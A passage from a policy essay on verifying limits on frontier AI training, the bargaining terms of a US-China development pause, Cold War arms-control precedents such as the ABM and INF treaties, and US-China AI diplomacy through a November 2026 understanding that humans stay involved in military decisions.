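|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites detect it reliably | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
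| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hotel's or supermarket's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A training limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP looks enforceable, because breaking it within a year would take around 100,000 chips. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP does not look enforceable, because a hidden shipping container of chips could exceed it in ten months. But the higher limit would also allow much larger models.

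The estimate that 10,000 chips is the smallest cluster that can be reliably detected comes from a single open study, in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if they are deliberately concealed. Smuggling adds to the problem because export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy chips secretly, and an honest declaration would require them to admit to these purchases. An amnesty for smuggled chips might therefore be a useful early term.

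Algorithmic progress is harder to observe than any building. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations to train today will take about $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ in three years, and a cheat could train it with an eighth of the chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which moves the problem towards the bottom rows of the table, or limit research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research and warns that its findings could serve as a guide for evaders. A new training method can fit in a few pages of notes, and a researcher can memorise it and take it elsewhere, so it is hard to imagine an inspection that would reliably find one.

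NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong approach to AI. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, it says, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. NIPP also expects that China would try to speed up while others slowed down, and would benefit. But inspectors can count two of the inputs NIPP lists, compute and chip factories, so the first objection is stronger against rules on research or on what a model may do than against a high limit on training.

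### A one-year pause with a twelve-month lead

Even with perfect verification, the United States and China would still have to decide what to agree to. The table shows a one-year pause that begins when the United States is 12 months ahead. It measures progress in months at each country's pace before the pause and assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress.

| Terms for the year | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead at the end |
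|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best American model | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| America stops and China runs at half speed | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| Both promise to stop, but China secretly runs at quarter speed | 0 | 3 | 9 months |

Two of these arrangements apply the same rule to both countries. If both stop development, China remains a year behind. If both agree not to go beyond the present American level, the United States has to stop immediately while China takes a year to catch up, and the American lead disappears. American negotiators would naturally describe the first arrangement as equal, while Chinese negotiators would say that of the second.

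Each government would compare these outcomes with the lead it expected without an agreement, not just with today's lead. Suppose each values the extra safety of a pause enough to accept a lead four months less favourable to it than the one it expected.

| Lead both expect without a deal | Final leads that both would accept | Would both agree to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 14 to 22 | No, Washington would refuse |
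| 12 months | 8 to 16 | Yes |
| 6 months | 2 to 10 | No, Beijing would refuse |

When the United States' lead is growing, a complete stop benefits China by keeping the lead from widening. When the lead is shrinking, a stop takes away China's chance to catch up. In that case, China might accept the half-speed arrangement, and so might the United States, since it expected to lose half its lead anyway.

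The two governments may also disagree about the trend. If Washington expects to lead by 18 months, Beijing expects that lead to be six, and each values the safety gained by stopping at four months of lead, Washington will accept no lead below 14 months and Beijing none above ten. If each valued the safety at eight months, Washington would accept a lead as small as ten months and Beijing one as large as 14, so both would agree to stop. Evidence that the technology is dangerous could therefore help the talks more than evidence about who is ahead.

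A lead also changes how much verification each side needs. A secret Chinese project at quarter speed would take four years to close a 12-month American lead, so the United States could tolerate a small amount of cheating. China has no such margin, because any secret American progress would widen the gap. Beijing could reasonably ask for stricter inspections of American companies than it accepted for its own, although Washington would probably find this hard to accept.

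An agreement to pause training would also have to cover chips. If American compute kept growing fourfold a year while training stopped, companies could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended, and much of the delay would be lost. Only two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production.

### What the leader could offer

If an equal stop leaves China behind, Washington could partly compensate it in some other way. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this might help. With a lead of 0.1, the laggard would keep to a mutual pause only if it considered disaster at least 2.8 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, that threshold would fall to about 1.7, so states that put the figure at 2 could sustain a pause. The model assumes, too generously, that the winner gives up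 nothing to provide the loser's share.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is one design for sharing the benefits of AI, modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. O'Keefe argues that the United States and its democratic allies can use their lead in AI to advance global security and prosperity. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use their control over the chip supply chain to stop outsiders from undercutting these rules. Because members would also be regulated, the design is more balanced than the entente strategy, which mainly puts conditions on others.

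The design suits countries with little advanced AI of their own, because they would gain technology and give up few ambitions. China already has strong models, many of which anyone can download for free. It would mostly face restrictions if it stayed out, and it would want a say in the rules if it joined.

What the members share also matters. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, recommends that Washington support useful AI applications overseas, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. The recipients would benefit but remain dependent on the supplier. After the Fable 5 ban, Beijing would also have reason to distrust an offer of access to American models.

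Chips are harder to take back, so relief from export controls would be a more convincing offer. Phillips-Robins argues in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the controls should keep America's total compute ahead instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. The simple formula used earlier for chip controls implies that China's lag would stay constant if the ratio between the two countries' compute did. China would then have more compute for its hospitals, factories and consumers without gaining on the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest that Washington might not need bans on whole countries if suppliers could verify how customers used exported chips. It could instead allow sales only to declared data centres, and China would gain compute by accepting inspection.

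The two governments could also trade in instalments, with the United States sending a shipment of chips for each quarter in which China kept to the limits. Neither would then risk much at a time, which partly answers the fear of broken promises. But China would keep the chips it had already received if it left the agreement. A remote off switch would let Washington disable them, but it would also make the chips far less attractive to Beijing.

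Security guarantees would require smaller concessions. The United States could promise not to sabotage Chinese data centres or use AI to threaten China's nuclear forces, and ask for the same in return. These promises address what a lagging state has most reason to fear. But inspectors could not verify them, and an American breakthrough would make them harder to believe.

Amodei would withhold advanced chips, the most tangible of these offers. In January 2026 he called selling them to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He would slow down together with China only with verification, and in his September plan he asks governments to take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without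 sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In the twelve-month example, that corresponds to both countries stopping or slowing equally. China would be most likely to accept this if it expected to fall further behind or was very afraid of an accident.

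## What earlier weapons build-ups achieved in negotiations

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, American officials claimed that building weapons quickly brings rivals to the negotiating table. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, who was seeking a nuclear treaty with Russia and China for the first Trump administration, said that if they refused, America knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) examines the treaties that people usually cite for this view. Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, finds that American build-ups were never the only cause of success and may sometimes have been unnecessary. Cooper (2025) replies in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* that the treaties followed the build-ups too often to be a coincidence.

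Cooper, a former Pentagon official who worked on arms control, makes the best case for building weapons in order to negotiate. He recommends "arms racing from behind", in which a country closes a gap until neither side expects to win. He writes that seeking nuclear superiority would "all but rule out" cooperative arms control, so his argument gives little support for a build-up by a country that is already ahead.

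### The atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* recounts that the Truman administration offered to dismantle them and put the world's atomic resources under an independent international authority. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. America would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before controls began. It rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

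Some historians blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its terms, which would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its work while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Others think Stalin would have refused any terms, since he had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. Either way, the American monopoly did not make Soviet leaders willing to accept even temporary inferiority. But the monopoly gave the Americans less leverage than it might seem, because their arsenal was still small and the Soviet army in Europe partly offset it.

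### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 President Johnson's administration proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear forces. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, Moscow refused because it was behind and a freeze would have cemented American superiority. Johnson tried again in 1967, when the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of 1968. He met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, that summer. Whenever Johnson brought up strategic arms, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject, because the Kremlin wanted to reach parity before it negotiated.

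By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead in numbers and supported a freeze, while President Reagan opposed one because it would lock in the Soviet advantage. Cooper uses this reversal to show how much relative strength shapes what governments will accept. It also shows why a state that is catching up refuses when the leading state asks it to stop.

The first success came in missile defence. The Soviet Union had begun to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow in 1966. Even a defensive system like this can make striking first less risky, because the attacker can shoot down missiles that survive the strike and are fired back. After the Glassboro summit, Johnson decided to build a thin American system. In March 1969 President Nixon redesigned it to protect missile and bomber bases and renamed it Safeguard. Nixon wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles as well as on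 defences.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened arms talks in November 1969. The following April the Americans offered to restrict each country's missile defences to its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. Later in 1970 the Soviets proposed a separate treaty on missile defences. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused because he would have lost his leverage over Soviet offensive missiles. A year later the Soviets accepted some limits on offensive missiles alongside the treaty. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to have no more than two defensive sites each, with up to 100 launchers per site, and to freeze their offensive launchers for five years. Safeguard, the American missile defence system, operated briefly at one site before the United States closed it as a waste of money.

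The Soviet position changed between 1967 and 1970, and Cooper thinks the American programmes were the reason. Woolf doubts that Safeguard frightened Moscow much. It had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and Soviet leaders may have had their own worries about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. But Safeguard would still have contributed to those worries. Kieninger reports that Moscow wanted to avoid a costly race in defences, and there would have been no such race if the United States had not been building any. By 1970 the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in offensive missiles, which removed its earlier reason to stall.

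Safeguard probably helped Kissinger get limits on offensive missiles, which Moscow had wanted to leave until later. It was less important for the limits on defences, because Moscow was ready to accept them two years before the treaty. In July 1971 the head of the Soviet delegation asked about a complete ban on missile defences, but Nixon blocked the idea. Nixon also tried to make the arms talks depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Moscow had only limited influence over North Vietnam's negotiators, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty while the war was escalating.

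### The warheads nobody traded

MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, let one missile carry several nuclear warheads to different targets. The United States began testing them in August 1968, partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow. MIRVs favour whoever strikes first. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up 100 missiles to destroy 50. If both sides' missiles carry three each, the same 100 missiles can destroy 150, along with the 450 warheads on them.

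Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Satellites or radar could have monitored a ban on flight tests. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. A ban on MIRVs would then have needed inspectors, whom Moscow would not admit. The United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970.

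Nixon did not want to ban MIRVs, which he considered the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Because Congress favoured a ban, the White House proposed one in April 1970 on terms it expected Moscow to refuse. The proposal required on-site inspections and would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production. America could then have kept making a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one at all. The Soviet counterproposal had no inspections and would have prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, which the Soviet Union still needed to do.

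In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that America would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year freeze, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles. Kissinger now wanted the Soviet Union to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while America kept its own MIRVs. He privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused. In November 1974, when both countries were deploying MIRVs, Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed to limit each country to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

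Kieninger calls this the "MIRV mistake". He acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal, because Nixon never let Smith make it and the Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs in the exploratory talks either. *Salt I*, written several years after the agreements, also describes the missing ban as a central failure and says that a ban was once possible. This Cold War case most resembles a lead in AI, because the advantage was in technology rather than numbers, the leader expected it to last, and outsiders could not measure it once the work was done. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and its monopoly lasted about four years.

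### American missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe, and its European members feared that an American president would not risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs. In December 1979 NATO made the dual-track decision. It would deploy almost 600 American missiles from 1983 and use the time until then to negotiate limits on both sides. This comes closer to Schelling's requirements than any of the other cases, because the threat was specific, it had a date, and Moscow had a way to avoid it. In November 1981 Reagan demanded that the Soviet Union eliminate all its missiles of this type in return for NATO cancelling its deployment.

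Moscow refused, tried to stir up public opposition in Western Europe, and left the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. It agreed to return in the winter of 1984–85, shortly before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. From late 1986 Gorbachev moved in stages towards Reagan's original demand, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, eight years after NATO's decision. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and each admitted the other's inspectors. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) reports that Moscow even gave up the SS-23, which it had only just deployed.

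American officials who worked on the treaty told Cooper that the deployment was essential. One recalled that the Soviets had not believed NATO would go through with it and became serious once it did. These officials helped carry out the policy, but their accounts agree with one another and fit the sequence of events. Woolf gives Gorbachev at least as much credit as the deployment. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet Union and reduce the burden of its armed forces, whereas his predecessors had responded to the same American missiles by walking out of the talks.

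Cooper objects that Moscow decided to return to the talks before Gorbachev took over. This is true, but Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reports that the Soviet Union came back with much the same positions it had held in 1983. His main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. If Podvig is right, the deployment may explain why Moscow resumed talking, but it doesn't explain why Moscow later accepted terms it had rejected for years. Gorbachev's aims explain that better. Still, without the American missiles, Washington would have had much less to give him in return.

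### Star Wars and the Reykjavik summit

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. Unlike the missile deployment in Europe, the programme came with no offer to stop. Moscow accused Washington of trying to make a first strike possible and demanded a ban on weapons in space.

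The Soviet Union also expanded its own programmes. In July 1985 its leaders approved two large sets of projects on missile defence and anti-satellite weapons. Many of these projects had begun in the 1970s, and Podvig describes how the Soviet defence industry used SDI to advance work it already wanted to do. A build-up may thus strengthen the people in the rival country who want to build more.

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated this as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). When the two leaders met in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and SDI research to stay in the laboratory. They came close to agreeing to eliminate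 all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the limit on SDI.

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) summarises both governments' records of the Reykjavik meeting. Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology once it worked, and he seemed sincere to Savranskaya and Blanton. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, said the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's promises to share the benefits of AI would face the same problem, since China would have to give something up before it received a technology that only the United States had.

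After the summit, Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the U.S. State Department, that Moscow had tied all nuclear arms control to "killing" SDI. But Gorbachev was already retreating. On 30 October 1986 the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests on the ground and in the air, but not in space. The following February Gorbachev separated the missiles in Europe from the other issues, as a Soviet diplomat told the American negotiator Paul Nitze, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. The two countries signed the INF Treaty within the year.

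Supporters of SDI argue that the Soviet Union had to make concessions because it could not afford to compete with the programme. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, claims only that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig concludes from the Soviet papers that SDI worried Moscow but was not decisive, and that it seriously complicated the arms talks. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat such a system cheaply. Podvig has the better evidence, although Cooper is right that leaders may fear a breakthrough that their scientists think unlikely. Gorbachev's offer in Reykjavik suggests that Moscow would have made some concessions to limit SDI. Reagan rejected the offer, and the INF Treaty became possible only after Moscow stopped insisting on limits to SDI.

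### Why bargaining chips acquire defenders

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or says it is building, so that it can give it up in exchange for something. Woolf sees a contradiction here, because a programme cannot both prove a country's commitment and be expendable. The contradiction is only partial. Suppose the Soviet Union would make concessions worth up to 30 to Washington to stop an American programme. If the programme is worth nothing to Washington, Moscow can wait for Congress to cancel it. If it is worth 10, Moscow has reason to make concessions and Washington has reason to accept them. If it is worth 40, no Soviet offer is high enough.

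A weapons programme tends to become more valuable to its government as it goes on. The government has to persuade legislators to fund it, and it is hard to justify spending billions on something it says it plans to cancel. In 1970 some members of Congress thought research alone would give Nixon enough leverage, but others, who prevailed, argued that he would have nothing to trade without a real deployment. A deployment creates jobs and contracts, and military planners come to rely on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved Johnson's negotiating position only after the first MIRV test, and they later opposed Smith's proposal that both countries stop where they were.

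From early on, some defenders of SDI opposed trading it for Soviet concessions. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued before a Reagan–Gorbachev meeting that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving up or delaying the programme. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that two days after Reykjavik, White House staff wrote talking points calling SDI "our best hope of a safer world". Anyone who believed this would have been foolish to trade the programme for a few hundred Soviet missiles.

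Defenders of new weapons can also demand funding for them in return for supporting a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank, points out that administrations told the Senate that many arms control agreements required full funding for new nuclear weapons. The institute offers this as a reason to keep funding them. But if the Senate will approve a limit on one weapon only in return for funding the next, the treaty does more to shift the race to new weapons than to end it.

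The MX, a large American missile with ten warheads, suggests that governments give up a bargaining chip when they no longer much want it. Reagan told Congress that he needed the MX to win reductions in the Soviet Union's heavy missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that he planned to cancel it, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty (START), signed in 1991, did not ban it. Cooper replies that START led Washington to curtail production of the missile and drop plans to put it on trains. The United States agreed to eliminate the MX only in 1993, when the Pentagon had largely lost interest in it. Washington had similar doubts about Safeguard. The missiles in Europe are a partial exception, because NATO had said it needed them whatever happened to the SS-20.

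A lead in AI would be harder to trade than any of these, because much of the burden of a limit would fall on the companies that own the models, while the United States as a whole would benefit from China's concessions. The chip controls now have defenders too, including Amodei.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | Explicit offer to stop | Rough parity | Practical verification | New Soviet leader | Result |
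|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | Yes, but only after controls were working | No | No | No | Refusal, and a Soviet bomb after 3 years |
| Safeguard | Yes | Yes, by 1972 | Yes, without inspectors | No | Treaty after 3 years |
| MIRVs | Only on terms meant to fail | Not in MIRVs | Yes, until testing ended | No | No ban, and Soviet MIRVs after 4 years |
| Missiles in Europe | Yes | Yes, after the deployment | Yes, with inspectors | Yes | Treaty after 8 years |
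| SDI | No | In missiles, not in defences | Never settled | Yes | No new limit on SDI |

Both successes had an offer to stop, rough parity and a way to check compliance. A new Soviet leader was not essential, since the ABM Treaty came about without one, and Gorbachev's arrival was not enough at Reykjavik. The table cannot show which condition mattered most, because the two successes share three of them. It also cannot give a success rate, because advocates and critics chose these cases for their fame, and a rate would require a list of every build-up, including the many that nobody tried to trade away. In Woolf's summary, the United States often expanded its nuclear forces during the Cold War and occasionally reached agreements to reduce them.

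Another treaty, START II, suggests that gains negotiated without parity may not last. In January 1993 the United States negotiated it with a nearly bankrupt Russia, which agreed to eliminate its heavy SS-18 missiles, a concession the United States had wanted for twenty years. Russian officials soon complained that they could not afford the forces the treaty allowed, and NATO's expansion and its intervention in Kosovo reminded them of their weakness. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, which had never entered into force. It kept the SS-18s and developed a new missile with ten warheads to replace them. Woolf calls START II an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength, but the gains lasted less than ten years.

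No one has made a comparable explicit offer in AI. Washington has not said what limits China would have to accept for it to end the chip controls, and the American companies have not said what would make them stop racing. China has also not had a change of leader comparable to Gorbachev's arrival in the Soviet Union. Xi Jinping has been in power since 2012.

Inspectors can verify some terms, such as a high limit on training compute, and the MIRV case suggests that the timing of an agreement matters. A large training run is much easier to monitor than a copy of the resulting model is to find, so a limit is easier to verify before both countries have trained the systems it is meant to prevent.

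The timing is also much less favourable than it was in the Cold War. Three years passed between Safeguard's announcement and the ABM Treaty, and the INF Treaty took eight. An American lead in AI of six to ten months would disappear during talks of that length unless American companies kept renewing it, which would mean racing throughout the negotiations.

The strategy would deliberately remove parity. By Cooper's logic, talks would become more likely as China closed the gap, because America would have more reason to offer something. China's nuclear policy supports this. Cooper quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who said in 2023 that China could not yet join arms control talks because its nuclear strength was "far from being on par" with that of America and Russia. China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly and can expect a stronger position later. If it expects its position in AI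 to improve too, it has the same reason to put off talks.

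## What brought the United States and China to talks on AI, 2023–2026

China put off nuclear arms control because it was behind, but it has discussed AI with the United States despite being behind in that too. Since 2023 the two governments have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an oral understanding about military decisions. They have not agreed on any limit on AI development.

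These talks have three common explanations. If the American lead gives Washington leverage, China should make concessions on American terms as the gap widens. If both governments are afraid of AI, both should act soon after alarming events, even the one that is ahead. If AI is mainly part of the trade relationship, agreements on it should come when the trade truce is being made or extended, and stall when the truce is in trouble.

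### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about a direct line between Beijing and Washington for AI emergencies. The two leaders authorised officials to begin talks the following year.

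Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that the Chinese naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so the extreme risks seemed abstract to them. Better assurances might reduce the suspicion, but convincing the Chinese that the risks are real would require evidence of danger.

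Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election. They affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise left both countries free to use AI for early warning or for drawing up options, so it was narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither government was known to want a machine to make the decision, so both probably gave up little by promising this. Sullivan valued the promise mostly as a sign that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

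Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it took a far more laissez-faire view and did not seem very interested. The lull lasted about a year and a half. Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce at the end of October 2025 without reviving the AI talks.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. The following month, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter." Washington was also accusing Chinese companies of theft. A White House memo in April had described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, though it did not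 say that Beijing had endorsed them.

In China, Mythos seems to have impressed people in the industry and strengthened the case for self-reliance. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and that some had said they might never catch their American competitors. A commentary in China-US Focus argued that Mythos made independent Chinese technology more urgent, because a blockade on advanced models and compute would gravely threaten national security. According to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026), Zhou, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June and said China needed its own system for attack and defence, though he was also promoting his company's product.

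Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Trade mattered to both leaders at least as much as AI. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Xi's talk of "strategic stability" aimed to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

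Progress then slowed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that the two governments had planned at least one dialogue meeting before Xi's September visit, but a week before he was due, Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, called such a meeting "entirely unlikely". Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a deal. The administration had, however, changed course on domestic policy over the summer and now supported a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

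### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" of AI. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in these remarks.

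Beijing seems to have objected most to Amodei's demand for continued chip controls. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay "packed with containment provisions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry replied that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute captured Beijing's difficulty by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the compute for frontier models.

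The day before Guo spoke, the official magazine *China Cyberspace* had published a more revealing text, a long article on AI risks by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the paper that it accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

Other accounts suggest that Chen worried mostly about people using AI against China. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he wrote about "hostile forces" spreading fabricated rumours, foreign agencies collecting secrets, and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in critical systems. He did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish republication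 of a New York Times report, notes that he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber among the new threats. He also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls.

Chen proposed stricter party and government supervision at home and faster progress. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he calls AI a strategic industry and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide, with security as "the baseline requirement". He also believes China must pursue its AI ambitions safely or risk losing the technological race to the United States, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA*. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching the talks as a rival and would never trade its political security for an international safety agreement.

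Trump refused to slow down too. He called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke more cautiously, saying both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". But a government can support human control without limiting how fast its companies work, so Trump may have been right that neither side wanted such a limit.

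### The September summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published nearly identical terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
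| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergencies | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using the old term. The difference in wording matters little in practice unless the two sides later disagree about whether "super intelligence" covers ordinary models.

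Neither government said which incidents it would report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the contents of a notification were also unclear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could be one trigger. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A channel should work better for accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to report it truthfully.

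CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip controls, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

### The unwritten understanding on military AI

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary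 Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent announced the result on CNBC the next day, and Reuters' account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his words. He described the agreement in three ways:

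- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

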